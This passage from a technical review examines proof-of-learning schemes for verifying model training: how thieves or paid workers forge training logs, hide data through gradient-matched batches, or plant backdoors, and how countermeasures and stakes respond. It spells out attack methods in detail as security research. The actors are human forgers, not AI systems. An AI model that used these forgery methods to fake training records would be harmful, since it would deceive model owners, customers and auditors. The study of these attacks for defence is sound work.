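71.5 / 780 ≈ 0.09.

Fang and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.008 of the reference distance, or 0.008 × 71.5 ≈ 0.57. Each jump is only about a sixth of that, so 125 intervals would be nearly enough.

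To reject these jumps, the verifier would need a tolerance below 0.0013 of the reference distance. Honest provers would then fail, because honest replay of ResNet-20 has an error of about 0.001 after a single step, and Zhang and colleagues measured 0.033 after 100 steps. Shorter checkpoint intervals defeated Attack II on CIFAR-100, but they don't help here. With a checkpoint at every step, the thief can divide the same distance into 78,000 jumps, each nearly 80 times smaller than the error of an honest one-step replay.

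Fang and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100, repeating each experiment five times. They assumed the strongest possible verifier, one that replays every interval. The forged logs had errors well below the tolerance throughout. On CIFAR-100 the errors were also less than a tenth of those from Attack II.

Interpolation takes about one arithmetic operation per weight for each checkpoint. Fang and colleagues estimate that it takes no more computation than one forward pass per update, and less than a fortieth of the computation Attack II needs. One forward pass is an overestimate for these models, because an image classifier uses most of its weights many times on every image, and a batch contains 128 images.

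The verification procedure takes the settings from the prover and does not test whether they are sensible, even though a person reading the log might wonder how a model could learn anything at such a low learning rate. Checking whether the checkpoints lie on a straight line would not be enough, because the thief can use any path with sufficiently small jumps. Fang and colleagues caught both this attack and Attack II with a tolerance that shrinks along with the update, but they could not show that it would stop every forgery.

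### Using honest updates as decoys

Fang and colleagues' other attack exploits the choice of intervals to check. Under the top-Q rule, the verifier replays only the Q largest updates in each epoch. Jia and colleagues had foreseen that a thief could make a few genuine updates very large to keep the verifier away from the false ones. Fang and colleagues turned this idea into the blindfold top-Q attack:

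1. The thief interpolates one checkpoint per epoch between a random start and the stolen weights.
2. At the beginning of each epoch, it trains honestly for Q intervals with a large learning rate and logs the results.
3. It interpolates the remaining checkpoints back to the start of the next epoch, keeping each jump smaller than any of the honest updates.

The thief can easily move the model back after the large updates because it has many intervals to do so. Suppose Q = 5, there is a checkpoint at every step, each epoch has 390 steps, and each honest update has length L. The five honest updates together move the model at most 5L. The thief spreads the return over the other 385 steps, so each needs to cover no more than about 0.013L. The model must also move 71.5/200, or about 0.36, towards the stolen weights in each epoch, which adds less than 0.001 to each of those steps. The honest updates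 are therefore easily the largest.

Fang and colleagues ran the attack with Q = 5 on the same two models. The verifier selected the five honest updates every time, and all of them passed. It would have found a false update if it had replayed a sixth. The attacker therefore needs to know Q, or at least to plant enough honest updates to fill all of the verifier's checks.

They put the average cost per step at

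3kQ/s + 1 forward passes

where s is the number of steps per epoch. The first term is the cost of the honest updates, and the second is again a generous allowance for interpolation. With Q = 5, k = 1 and s = 390, the total is 1.04, compared with about 3 for honest training.

The thief has to run kQ real training steps per epoch, the same number that the verifier replays. In the example that is five steps out of 390, or 1.3% of the run. The verifier can force the thief to run more steps by raising k or Q, but it must then replay just as many more itself. It would do better to choose some intervals at random, although a thief could guard against this by combining the two attacks, declaring a near-zero learning rate for the false intervals and keeping their jumps below δ.

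### Can a thief make every step genuine?

The successful attacks all produce logs in which most checkpoints did not come from training. A more careful verifier might reject such logs, so Fang and colleagues also looked for a sequence of genuine training steps that takes little compute and ends at the stolen weights. All three methods they tried failed.

They first tried choosing the order of the training data. Starting from a new model, they took one training step on each example in the dataset separately, and none of these steps brought the model closer to the stolen weights. The same was true after they trained the new model for 200 epochs to imitate the stolen one. A batch's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so reordering the batches is unlikely to work either.

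The researchers then tried inventing data, alternating between training the model and changing the data to pull the model towards the stolen weights. The two goals conflicted. When the model moved closer to the stolen weights, its training loss tended to rise, and vice versa. Finally, they gave the thief control over the optimizer. After every few honest steps, the thief combined the recent updates in whatever proportions brought the model closest to the stolen weights. The distance fell steadily, but it was still far from zero after as much computation as the honest run had used.

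These failures suggest that a thief who knows a model's final weights cannot easily find a genuine training run that leads to them. However, the evidence comes from two small image classifiers, and Fang and colleagues accept that other methods may succeed.

A thief may not need a genuine training path to the stolen weights if it can hide what its training program does. Jia and colleagues dismissed the attack of penalizing distance from the stolen weights during training, because the thief would have to declare the penalty. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that whether the penalty is revealed depends on how the prover specifies its training algorithm. If the prover submits an executable program, the verifier can run it but can't easily tell that it contains the stolen weights.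 If the prover submits a written description instead, the verifier has to implement the algorithm itself and reproduce the prover's results, which may be impractical.

With a large enough penalty, the model reaches the stolen weights in far fewer epochs than honest training takes. Every step replays correctly because the verifier runs the same program, including the penalty. Chang and colleagues found this forgery harder to distinguish from honest training than most of the others they simulated. A verifier could avoid the problem by accepting only standard optimizers and loss functions, run from its own copy of the software, but this would exclude developers who use custom ones.

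### Forging logs when the verifier has no data

Some proposals avoid replay because the owner may not be able to share its training data. In 2023 Liu, Li and colleagues, in *Provenance of Training without Training Data*, proposed that the owner hand over only a chain of checkpoints. The verifier tests the chain for six properties that it should have if it came from real training, such as a small maximum distance between neighbouring checkpoints. Liu and colleagues argued that a thief could hardly satisfy all six together without training a model. They also tested attacks by thieves who knew exactly how the scheme worked.

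Chang and colleagues forged a chain by training in reverse. The thief starts with the stolen model and trains it on data with some wrong labels, so that it gradually gets worse. At the same time, a penalty pulls its weights towards the random starting weights W₀. The thief reduces

L(false data) + α d(W, W₀)

where α sets the strength of the pull, and saves checkpoints along the way. Listed in the opposite order, these checkpoints show a random model that slowly becomes the stolen one. A larger α makes the process shorter and cheaper.

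In a test with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the honest and forged chains had equal values on five of the six properties. The sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, should be smaller for the honest chain, but it was 0.021 for the honest chain and 0.019 for the forged one.

The original scheme, by Liu and colleagues, assumed that a thief had at most about a tenth of the owner's data and didn't know the starting weights. Chang and colleagues gave their thief the full dataset and the owner's random seed, and therefore the starting weights. They also saved a checkpoint every five epochs instead of every epoch, which gives the verifier less to examine. They argue that these changes are more realistic because owners often train on public datasets and saving every epoch takes a lot of storage. The case for giving the thief the random seed is weaker, since an owner can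 keep it secret. One comparison on one small network shows that the six tests can fail under these conditions, but not how often they would.

A more basic weakness of these statistical tests is that they examine only the checkpoints, while replay at least connects each checkpoint to particular data and a particular calculation. A thief can calculate the same statistics and adjust the chain of checkpoints until the statistics look right.

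### Forging without the final weights

A worker who trains a model for a customer has no final weights to work backward from. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, distinguish forging a proof for a particular model, the problem Jia and colleagues mainly addressed, from falsely claiming a reward for training. Su and colleagues study outsourced jobs in which the customer fixes the starting weights, dataset, batch order and optimizer settings before work begins.

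These conditions rule out most of the attacks in their published form. The worker has no stolen weights to interpolate towards and can't declare a near-zero learning rate. It can't use Attacks II and III either, because the customer supplied the data and can check whether the worker used altered images, though the worker can still misrepresent the data in subtler ways. If the worker logs a checkpoint with unchanged weights, the verifier's replay will change the weights by a normal amount and reveal the difference, unless that amount is smaller than δ.

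The decoy attack still partly works. The worker can't enlarge its honest updates by raising the learning rate, but it can shrink the dishonest ones, because the top-Q rule compares only relative sizes. It could train properly for Q intervals in each epoch and fill the others with small updates that take little compute and that the verifier would never select. The quality of the model limits how much the worker can fake. A worker who did only 1.3% of the training would hand over a model that the customer would soon recognize as poor. Faking a smaller share of the training would be harder to notice.

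A worker can also still exploit the tolerance to save computation, for example by leaving out part of the batch, and pass if the resulting error is smaller than δ. Or it can do all the work and use the tolerance to manipulate the model. Su and colleagues tested a provider who makes a small change to each gradient to alter particular predictions while staying within the verifier's limits. The attack succeeded against proof-of-learning even when the log had a checkpoint at every step.

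Part of the reason, according to Su and colleagues, is that a single distance can hide a change concentrated in a few weights. In the ResNet-20 example, an error of 0.57 spread evenly over all 270,000 weights changes each by about 0.001. The same error concentrated in 100 weights changes each by 0.057, about half the typical size of a weight in that model. The verifier would accept either, and the worker could add another such change in the next interval. Some deviations are also harder to see in the weights because optimizers often clip or rescale gradients before applying them.

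If the customer checks only the quality of the result, a lazy worker can skip training altogether. *DeRelayL* (2026) describes a system in which volunteers take turns improving a shared model and receive the updated model in return. A worker can add a little random noise to the model it receives and submit the result as its own contribution. The noise hardly affects performance, so the submission can pass, and the worker gets back its deposit and receives the updated model for almost no work. The system also ranks submissions and accepts only the best, but scores depend partly on chance, so a lazy worker may still outrank an honest one.

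Some workers can arrange to have the final weights before a training job starts, as a model thief does. Zhao and colleagues consider open networks where anyone can post a training job and anyone can be paid for completing it. A cheat can train a model once, post the same job under another name, and claim the reward without training the model again. Because the cheat also wrote the job description, they may be able to choose the learning rate and the data too.

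## Can a training log lie about the data?

The forgeries described so far contain checkpoints that did not come from training. A developer who trained a model and wants to hide some of its data already has genuine checkpoints and only needs to change which examples the log lists. Researchers call this data forging.

A batch affects a training step only through its average gradient. If the developer can find another batch, B′, whose gradient nearly matches that of the true batch, a verifier who replays the step with B′ will get nearly the same weights. If the difference in weights is within the tolerance δ, the log still counts as a valid proof-of-learning, even though it lists data the developer did not use at that step.

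### Pretending to remove a record

Thudi, Jia and colleagues introduced data forging in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR give people a right to have their data erased, so a developer may have to prove it has done so. In exact unlearning, the developer retrains the model without those examples. In approximate unlearning, it adjusts the existing weights to approximate what retraining would have produced.

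A developer cannot prove exact unlearning with a training log in which the deleted record never appears. Thudi and colleagues, who call this a "proof of unlearning", explain that the developer can forge such a log by taking the original and replacing every batch that contains the record with one that has similar gradients. The model remains unchanged. Jia and colleagues' security argument doesn't apply here because it concerned a thief who has only the final weights, whereas this developer has the entire log.

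The developer finds a replacement by drawing examples at random from the data it is allowed to keep, forming many candidate batches, and choosing the one with the closest gradient. Thudi and colleagues also prove that if two datasets come from the same distribution, the chance of a match within any tolerance above zero approaches 100% as the batches grow. This happens because the average gradient of a very large batch is close to the distribution's average, whichever examples the batch contains.

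Forging also undermines approximate unlearning. If the same weights can result from training with or without a record, their closeness to a retrained model does not show that the model has unlearned the record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can prove only that it ran a particular unlearning algorithm, and that this proof requires an outside audit of the computation.

### Denying that a record was in the training data

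A developer could also forge a log to deny having trained a model on a particular record. Membership inference uses statistical tests to estimate whether a model was trained on a given record, often from how low the model's loss on that record is. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* describes how a developer could dispute a correct finding with a "proof of repudiation", a forged log that leads to almost the same model without using the record.

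The paper also reduces the computation needed to prepare such logs for a whole dataset by reusing replacement batches and using one log for several records. For 5,000 records, with 200 candidate batches per search, its formulas give about 1,500 gradient computations per training step, compared with a million for separate searches. The paper reports valid repudiations for at least 98.8% of the records in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. A repudiation counted as valid if the forged log led to weights close to the original ones and membership tests gave the same results for both models.

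Training on an unusual record is harder to deny. In logistic regression, a simple model with one layer of weights, the gradient for an example is a multiple of that example. If no combination of the other records can reproduce a record's direction, no single replacement can match its gradient. The paper proves this for batches of one record and predicts a similar problem with outliers in larger models.

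Spot checks are unlikely to find these forgeries. The paper's CIFAR-10 runs had 20 epochs of 500 steps, so a given record appeared in about 20 of the 10,000 batches. A verifier who replayed 44 random steps would have an 8% chance of examining one of those 20. Replaying the largest updates would not help either, because the developer has not changed the checkpoints or the distances between them.

### How closely do forged batches match?

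A forged step has to look like an honest step with some hardware noise, but the papers that proposed these attacks did not measure how much noise to expect. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured this noise in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024). They trained four small models, the largest with 5.7 million weights, on tables, images and text. They saved a checkpoint at every step and repeated each step ten times.

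With standard 32-bit arithmetic, the weights after an honest replay differed from the logged ones by at most about 10⁻⁶ in straight-line distance. The largest difference rose to about 7 × 10⁻⁵ with float16 and 6 × 10⁻⁴ with bfloat16, two 16-bit formats that speed up training. Model size and batch size had little effect.

Replacing a whole batch with a forged one produced an error at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in 32-bit and float16 training, and about 100 times in bfloat16. Replacing a single record sometimes produced a much smaller error, because the rest of the batch stayed the same. With batches of 2,000 in 32-bit training, the error from replacing one record ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest error. In bfloat16 with batches of 100, some single-record replacements produced errors no larger than honest noise.

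The error depended on how well the model already predicted the record. A record with a low loss has a small gradient, so the developer can swap it for another record with a small gradient and barely affect the average gradient. Early in training, losses and gradients are larger and good substitutes are harder to find. A developer who wants to erase a record must replace it in every epoch, including the early ones. Suliman and colleagues tested both known search methods, random sampling and replacing each record with its nearest neighbour in the same class, and conclude that a well-informed verifier would detect the existing attacks. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a cryptographic scheme for proving unlearning, includes countermeasures against both methods.

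### Can two different batches have exactly the same gradient?

A forged batch whose gradients exactly matched the original's would pass at any tolerance. Suliman and colleagues prove that no such batch exists for batches of one in a fully connected network, where each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. In the first layer, the gradient for the biases is an error signal, and the gradient for the weights is that signal multiplied by the input. Unless the signal is zero, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the input, so a different input could not have produced the same two gradients.

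Averaging over a larger batch removes this protection. Suppose each of b examples consists of d numbers and the first hidden layer has d₁ units. To preserve the gradient, it is enough to preserve the first layer's weight gradient, which has d × d₁ entries, and its output for every example, which adds d₁ × b more. If the examples contain more numbers than there are conditions to meet, that is, if

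db > d₁(d + b),

then infinitely many altered batches have exactly the same gradient. For MNIST images, with 784 pixels, and a first layer of 100 units, the condition holds for batches of at least 115. It can never hold if the first layer is as wide as the input or wider, though other kinds of exact forgery might still exist.

These solutions are rarely usable because pixels must be whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the equations don't enforce this. The altered images therefore usually contain impossible values that a verifier can spot. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid image batch may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

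Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, study how rare approximate matches are. For smooth loss functions and under some conditions on the gradients, they show that the volume of the set of examples whose gradients come within ε of a target shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where r is roughly the number of directions in which an example can change without much effect on the gradient. If d − r is 100, making ε ten times smaller reduces this bound by a factor of 10⁵⁰. A forger searches deliberately, however, and needs only one match, so rarity alone does not prevent forgery. Dixit and colleagues argue that a forger would have to use highly unusual examples, which an auditor could find by comparing the batches with ordinary data. Ordinary records would pass that comparison, but in Suliman and colleagues' tests they usually failed to match the gradient closely enough.

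### Choosing a tolerance for claims about data

To check which data a developer used, the verifier needs a much tighter tolerance than Jia and colleagues proposed for ownership disputes. Their proposed tolerance for ResNet-20 comes to about 0.7. Even if a forged step had 10,000 times the largest 32-bit error that Suliman and colleagues measured, it would miss the logged weights by only about 0.01. The two teams used different models, so the comparison is rough, but a tolerance of 0.7 would leave a lot of room for forged batches.

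The tolerance also has to suit the prover's hardware. For the small network LeNet, replaying on the same GPU model gave errors of about 10⁻⁸, and on a different one about 10⁻⁷. With deterministic operations, the error on the same GPU model fell to zero, but the error between models was about 10⁻⁶. A verifier who set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ after testing only its own machine would reject an honest prover who had trained on a different GPU model. If the verifier loosened the tolerance, some forged batches would pass.

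In earlier work on data forging, Baluta and colleagues proposed accepting no error. Suliman and colleagues agree that this is possible with the original hardware, software and random seeds, but consider it unrealistic in general. Their results rely on a checkpoint at every step, which allows a tighter tolerance than longer intervals would. Even with a suitable tolerance, proving that a record was absent requires replaying every step, which they acknowledge may be impossible for large models.

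### Deriving the data order from the data

Choi and colleagues block many after-the-fact changes by taking away the developer's freedom to choose the order of the data. The developer hashes every example, joins the hashes with a random number r, and hashes the result to obtain a seed:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

A public algorithm then uses the seed to generate the starting weights and the order of the examples. Removing one record changes the seed and therefore the entire order. A developer who later declares a dataset without that record must also declare a new order, which won't match the checkpoints. The developer can't easily design examples to produce particular gradients either, because it must fix the dataset before it knows the weights at each step.

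The method does not stop a developer who plans the deception in advance, because they can compute the seed from an acceptable dataset, follow the resulting order, and add undeclared examples during training. The method also requires the developer to have the data before training on it. It can handle a series of datasets, each with its own seed, but it therefore cannot handle reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data.

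### Does the model remember its latest batches?

To check that the checkpoints match the declared order, Choi and colleagues use the fact that models briefly memorize what they have just seen. They define the memorization of an example x by a model with weights W as

M(x, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on x.

The held-out examples come from the same dataset, but the developer doesn't train on them. M is high when the model predicts x better than it predicts similar text it wasn't trained on. For each interval between checkpoints, the verifier calculates how much M rose for the examples the developer says it used in that interval. In honest runs, the rise is usually largest at the checkpoint right after the interval.

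The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern in the published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, and it was clearer in the larger models. The pattern weakened towards the end of training as the learning rate fell.

The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the examples. It computes the loss four times for each sampled example: twice on the declared data, once on held-out data and once on data from elsewhere in the run. Each computation takes about a third as much work as training on the example, so the test takes 0.01 × 4/3, or about 1.3%, of the compute used for training. This doesn't include replaying any intervals that look suspicious.

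Choi and colleagues tried four attacks on GPT-2:

- They joined two training runs after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the data from before it.
- They invented checkpoints by interpolation. The forged log had a plausible loss curve, but the invented checkpoints did not show the usual memorization of the preceding data.
- They skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data in an interval. Even the smallest omission was distinguishable from honest training.
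- They added undeclared data to one interval, either 50% more web text or 5% more text from GitHub. The memorization test found nothing, but the weights moved unusually far, and replaying the interval revealed the difference.

The test for skipped data looks for declared examples that the model did not memorize. Suppose the verifier finds that 10% of held-out examples fall below a certain level of memorization. Any declared examples the developer skipped should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should also fall below that level. If only 1% of all declared examples do, the developer skipped at most about a tenth of the declared data.

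No such test exists for added data, because the verifier does not know which examples to look for. It has to look for unusual movements in the weights and replay randomly chosen parts of the training. A developer could also skip some declared data to make room for the hidden data, so that the weights move a normal distance. The skipped-data test might catch a large substitution, but Choi and colleagues say their method would miss a modest amount of data added in a few intervals. They therefore do not claim to detect backdoors or the use of particular copyrighted works. They also warn that a developer might disguise a large change by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while.

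*PoTS* (2025) likewise argues that existing checks are ineffective against backdoors that change the weights only slightly. It proposes checking training step by step and reports that examining only a language model's last layer or layers is enough to detect backdoors.

### Planting marked examples

A customer who pays for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on the customer's data, may get no checkpoints. *vTune* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that only requires querying the finished model. The customer copies a few examples from its dataset, then adds a trigger phrase to the end of each copied prompt and an unlikely phrase, the signature, to the beginning of each copied answer. It mixes these marked copies into the data it sends to the provider. After the fine-tuning, it sends the model about ten of the marked prompts and checks whether the answers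 begin with the signature.

In most of the tests, the marked copies made up 0.5% of the dataset, and the provider passed if at least 10% of the marked prompts produced the signature. The table shows how often honestly fine-tuned models produced it.

| Dataset | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 93% | 98% |
| Chat conversations | 99% | 100% |
| Reading comprehension | 88% | 99% |
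| Japanese news summaries | 61% | 36% |
| Medical questions | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | 92% | 60% |

All of these models would pass if the customer tried every marked prompt. With ten independent queries and a response rate of 36%, an honest provider would fail about 1% of the time. The original models had essentially no chance of producing the signatures, and the fine-tuned models never produced one in 100 ordinary prompts. Zhang, Pal and colleagues report p-values between about 10⁻³⁴ and 10⁻⁴⁶ for a provider who guesses the signature. They estimated the most likely signature from only 1,600 samples per dataset, so the true chance of a correct guess could be higher, but it would still be negligible.

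A provider could do better than guessing by training on only part of the data. Zhang, Pal and colleagues calculate that if a dataset of 10,000 examples contains 50 marked ones and the customer requires half of the signatures, the provider must train on about 51% of the data to have an even chance of passing. This assumes the model returns the signature only for marked examples it has trained on. But all the marked examples share one trigger and one signature, and in another test five examples were enough for Gemma 2B to learn them. A provider who trained on a random tenth of the data would include at least five marked examples about 57% of the time, and in those cases might well pass.

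The provider could also look for the marked examples and train only on those. When Zhang, Pal and colleagues asked GPT-4o, then a leading model, to find suspicious patterns, it succeeded only when 10 of 100 examples were marked, though today's models are much more capable. A simple search for repeated phrases may also be enough. When the researchers collected the examples containing the most common ten-word phrases, they found the signature after collecting 0.5% of the recipe and reading-comprehension data, the same share they had marked. Shorter phrases usually worked much less well, and the researchers argue that a provider would not know which length to use, but it could try several with little computation.

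Zhang, Pal and colleagues also tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Every marked prompt produced the signature, and they concluded that OpenAI was providing the service as stated. The result shows that OpenAI trained the models on at least some of the supplied data, but not how many times the training went through the data or whether it updated all the weights or only a small added set.

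## Can commitments, random checks and penalties stop forgery?

Forged training logs passed verification because the tolerance was fixed, the verifier's choice of intervals was predictable, and the prover chose its own data, settings and randomness. Researchers have proposed repairs for each weakness, which work best when the verifier can impose them before training starts. However, nobody has proved that replay with a tolerance is secure. Other researchers accept that some forgeries will pass and try to make them unprofitable.

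### Scaling the tolerance to the update

The infinitesimal update attack works because the tolerance δ stays the same however small the updates are. Fang and colleagues propose judging the error against the size of the update instead. Let g be the update in the log, Wₜ₊ₖ − Wₜ, and g′ the update that the verifier gets by replaying the same interval. The verifier accepts the interval only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

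where ‖ ‖ means straight-line length and α is a constant, which they set to 1. The rule limits the difference in direction as well as in length. With α = 1, the difference between the two updates must be shorter than either of them, so the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees.

In the ResNet-20 example, the thief moved the weights by about 0.09 per interval, well below the fixed tolerance of 0.57. The replayed update is almost zero, so the new rule allows almost no error, and the jump of 0.09 fails. Attack II, which alters images until the gradient nearly vanishes, fails for the same reason. Honest provers with low learning rates don't seem to fail, since a model trained at a rate 100 times lower than usual passed in all five runs.

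Fang and colleagues say that the rule stops all the attacks known at the time, but their test covers only the two that exploit the tolerance. The rule can't expose a false interval that the verifier never replays, so the decoy attack still works if the verifier keeps checking the largest updates. A thief can also pass by hiding code in the training program that pulls the model towards the stolen weights, because every step replays correctly. With α = 1, the rule allows an error almost as large as the update, which may let a worker leave out part of a batch. A verifier could limit this by applying both the fixed and the scaled tolerance.

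Fang and colleagues can't show that this tolerance is the best possible, but they prove that each kind of forgery has a largest tolerance that keeps the share of accepted forgeries below a chosen limit. If that maximum is below the smallest tolerance that accepts enough honest updates, no tolerance can meet both goals.

### Taking choices away from the prover

Zhao and colleagues designed a scheme for open networks that pay people to train models. It relies on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together by adding blocks of records. In its basic form, the scheme works as follows:

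1. The job fixes the dataset, the learning rate, the starting weights and the number of epochs.
2. The network hashes the latest block together with the prover's identity. The result is a random seed that determines the order of the batches.
3. The prover trains the model in stages and publishes a hash of the checkpoint at the end of each stage.
4. The verifier then picks stages at random, using a secret of its own.
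5. The prover hands over the checkpoints before and after each chosen stage. The verifier checks their hashes, repeats the stage, and rejects the proof if the weights differ at all.

The fixed learning rate blocks the infinitesimal update attack, and the fixed dataset blocks attacks that alter images. Randomly choosing which stages to check after the prover has published its hashes makes decoys nearly useless. In the decoy attack on ResNet-20, only five of the 390 intervals in each epoch were genuine, so a single random check would land on a false one almost 99% of the time. The exact comparison removes the tolerance that a worker could use to drop part of a batch or make small changes to the gradients.

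The seed blocks a cheat who trains a model in advance and then posts the same job to collect the reward. Nobody knows the seed until the latest block exists, so the earlier run will have used the wrong batch order. Because the seed includes the prover's identity, a thief can't submit someone else's log either. A cheat who can also choose the learning rate could still set it to zero, which makes the final weights equal the starting weights whatever the seed. The network would have to refuse such jobs.

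Some of these protections also help when the prover supplies its own data. Fang and colleagues point out that if the prover must commit to every batch when it submits the proof, a forger has to prepare all its altered data in advance. Without that commitment, the forger could wait and alter only the batches the verifier asked for.

The random draw needs protection too. When Zhao and colleagues use several verifiers, each broadcasts a random number, and the numbers together determine which stages they check. The protocol does not make verifiers commit to their numbers first, so the last to broadcast could see the others and choose its own to help a dishonest prover. If 10% of the stages were false and the verifiers checked 50, roughly one number in 200 would avoid every false stage, and a computer could find one almost instantly. Verifiers could largely prevent this by publishing hashes of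 their numbers before revealing them.

Su and colleagues also draw intervals to check only after the provider has finished training and posted its commitments. Their scheme records the limits on acceptable error on the blockchain before the work starts, so neither side can adjust them to suit the result.

### Why has nobody proved replay secure?

According to Fang and colleagues, a security proof for proof-of-learning would need three assumptions:

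- Reproducibility: when the verifier repeats an honest step, the error stays within a known limit.
- Representativeness: the verifier can find a subset of the updates that contains an invalid one whenever the full log does.
- Cheapness: someone who knows the final weights cannot find a valid log that leads to them for less than the expected cost of honest training.

Unpredictable hardware noise makes reproducibility hard to establish. Choosing a representative subset would require a selection method that accounts for how updates depend on each other, which the top-Q rule does not. Random checks avoid the need for a representative subset, but they can miss a forgery that contains few false intervals.

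Even if the verifier replayed every step exactly, a forger might still produce a log of valid steps with less computation than honest training. The loss of a deep network has many minima, and training can reach each of them by many routes. Nobody knows whether knowing a minimum in advance reduces the computation needed to find a route to it. The question hardly matters in simpler problems with a single minimum, because anyone who trains to the end arrives at the same model.

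Fang and colleagues have a partial result. If a method can find valid logs using little compute, and honest runs all take similar amounts of compute, the method will mostly produce logs that honest training would rarely produce. A verifier might be able to detect this, but they do not offer a test.

The open problem in learning theory matters less for paid jobs when the network imposes the seed. If the job and the seed fix every input and replay is exact, only one log is valid, and a worker who submits any other must have faked at least one stage. Zhao and colleagues can therefore prove theorems about their scheme without solving the open problem. The owner of an existing model can't benefit, because the network has to impose the seed before training begins.

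### Reconstructing data from the checkpoints

Chang and colleagues propose a different test for ownership disputes. The prover hands over its checkpoints and an executable training program but keeps its data private. The verifier tries to create data that would explain the checkpoints, then tests whether models can learn anything useful from that data.

The verifier starts with a small set of synthetic images and picks a stretch of the log at random. It trains from the first checkpoint in that stretch, using the prover's program and the synthetic images, and measures the distance between the resulting model and the last checkpoint. It then adjusts the images to reduce that distance and repeats the process, 300 times in the experiments. This technique, trajectory matching, comes from research on compressing large datasets into small ones. The verifier then trains three new models on the synthetic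 images and measures their average accuracy on real test images. If several people claim the same model, the one whose log leads to the highest accuracy wins.

The test should work because honest checkpoints contain information about the data that produced them. A thief who interpolates between two sets of weights doesn't use the data, and one who adds a pull towards the stolen weights relies on it less. Chang and colleagues prove that honest logs share more information with their data than logs from manipulated training programs do. However, their proof assumes that no program can reach the stolen weights with less computation than honest training unless those weights are built into it. That comes close to assuming that honest training takes the least computation, which Fang and colleagues could not prove.

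The experiments used three image classifiers on each of two datasets. The table shows the accuracy from the honest log divided by the accuracy from the forged one. A ratio above 1 means the test identified the right owner. The verifier used 500 synthetic images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100.

| Forgery | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden pull towards the stolen weights | 1.07–1.31 | 1.16–1.54 |
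| Near-zero learning rate | 1.19–2.99 | 1.96–9.00 |
| Interpolated checkpoints | 1.43–3.05 | 1.69–10.8 |
| Training in reverse | 1.19–2.33 | 2.58–4.37 |

The honest owner won every comparison in the table, but a 7% margin based on three retrained models would be weak evidence in court. The result also depends on the number of synthetic images. With only 10 or 100 images for CIFAR-10, at least one forger beat the honest owner in every setting where the method produced a result.

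The test compares claimants, so it works only if the real owner comes forward. A thief who is the only claimant wins by default once the log passes the basic checks on its structure and starting weights. Chang and colleagues also expect difficulties with large language models, because most trajectory-matching methods were designed for images and verifying so many weights would take a lot of computation.

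### When does cheating stop paying?

Zhao and colleagues replace the goal of catching every forgery with what they call incentive security, which means that a worker earns most by training honestly. Suppose a job pays R and costs C to do honestly, and the worker puts down a stake S, a deposit that it loses if the verifier catches it cheating. The worker fakes a share f of the training and so saves fC. If the verifier catches it with probability p, its expected profit is

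(1 − p)R − pS − (1 − f)C.

An honest worker earns R − C. Cheating is therefore less profitable than honesty when

p(R + S) > fC

or, in words, when the expected loss is greater than the saving.

Suppose a job pays $120,000 and costs $100,000 in computing. If the verifier replays one random interval exactly, a worker who fakes 10% of the intervals saves $10,000 but has a 10% chance of losing the $120,000 payment, an expected loss of $12,000. Faking any other share also loses money on average, because the saving and the chance of detection both rise in proportion to the share faked. One check per job is therefore enough to make forgery unprofitable, even if the worker posts no stake, as long as the job pays more than it costs.

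This agrees with experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who trained small image classifiers in 1,000 stages and set the reward at twice the cost of training, with no penalty. When workers were not competing, honest training earned the most even with one check. With ten or more checks, a cheating worker lost money unless it did at least 90% of the work. If workers race for the reward, faking stages also improves their chance of finishing first, so the verifier may need more checks. For a similar job with no penalty, the paper's general guarantee requires at least 16 checks, but this number grows only with the logarithm of the number of stages.

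Stakes become important when the customer doesn't audit every job. Suppose it audits one job in 20, chosen at random after the work is done. A worker who fakes the whole job saves $100,000 and has a 5% chance of losing the payment and the stake, so the stake must exceed

$100,000 / 0.05 − $120,000 = $1.88 million.

Replaying more of each audited job doesn't reduce this figure, because the first check already exposes a worker who faked everything. Such a worker also finishes almost immediately and can take another job. To make each fully faked job lose money on average, the customer has to raise the stake to $2.28 million.

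Few small workers could afford that stake, and honest ones would sometimes lose it. If honest work failed 0.5% of audits, the rate Su and colleagues plan for, an honest worker would lose its payment and stake about once in 4,000 jobs. These losses would average only $600 per job, but a single one would wipe out the profits from 120 jobs.

The calculation also assumes that the worker gains only the computing it saves. Suppose planting a backdoor is worth $10 million to the worker and requires faking 0.1% of the intervals. A verifier that replays 44 random intervals in every job has a 4.3% chance of catching the worker, so the stake would have to be about $230 million to deter the attack. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a worker may profit from corrupting the model and suggest adding anomaly detection, which they leave to future research.

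### Why would a verifier bother to check?

If penalties deter all cheating, every proof is genuine and a verifier can save money by approving proofs without checking them. Once verifiers stop checking, cheating becomes profitable again. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma.

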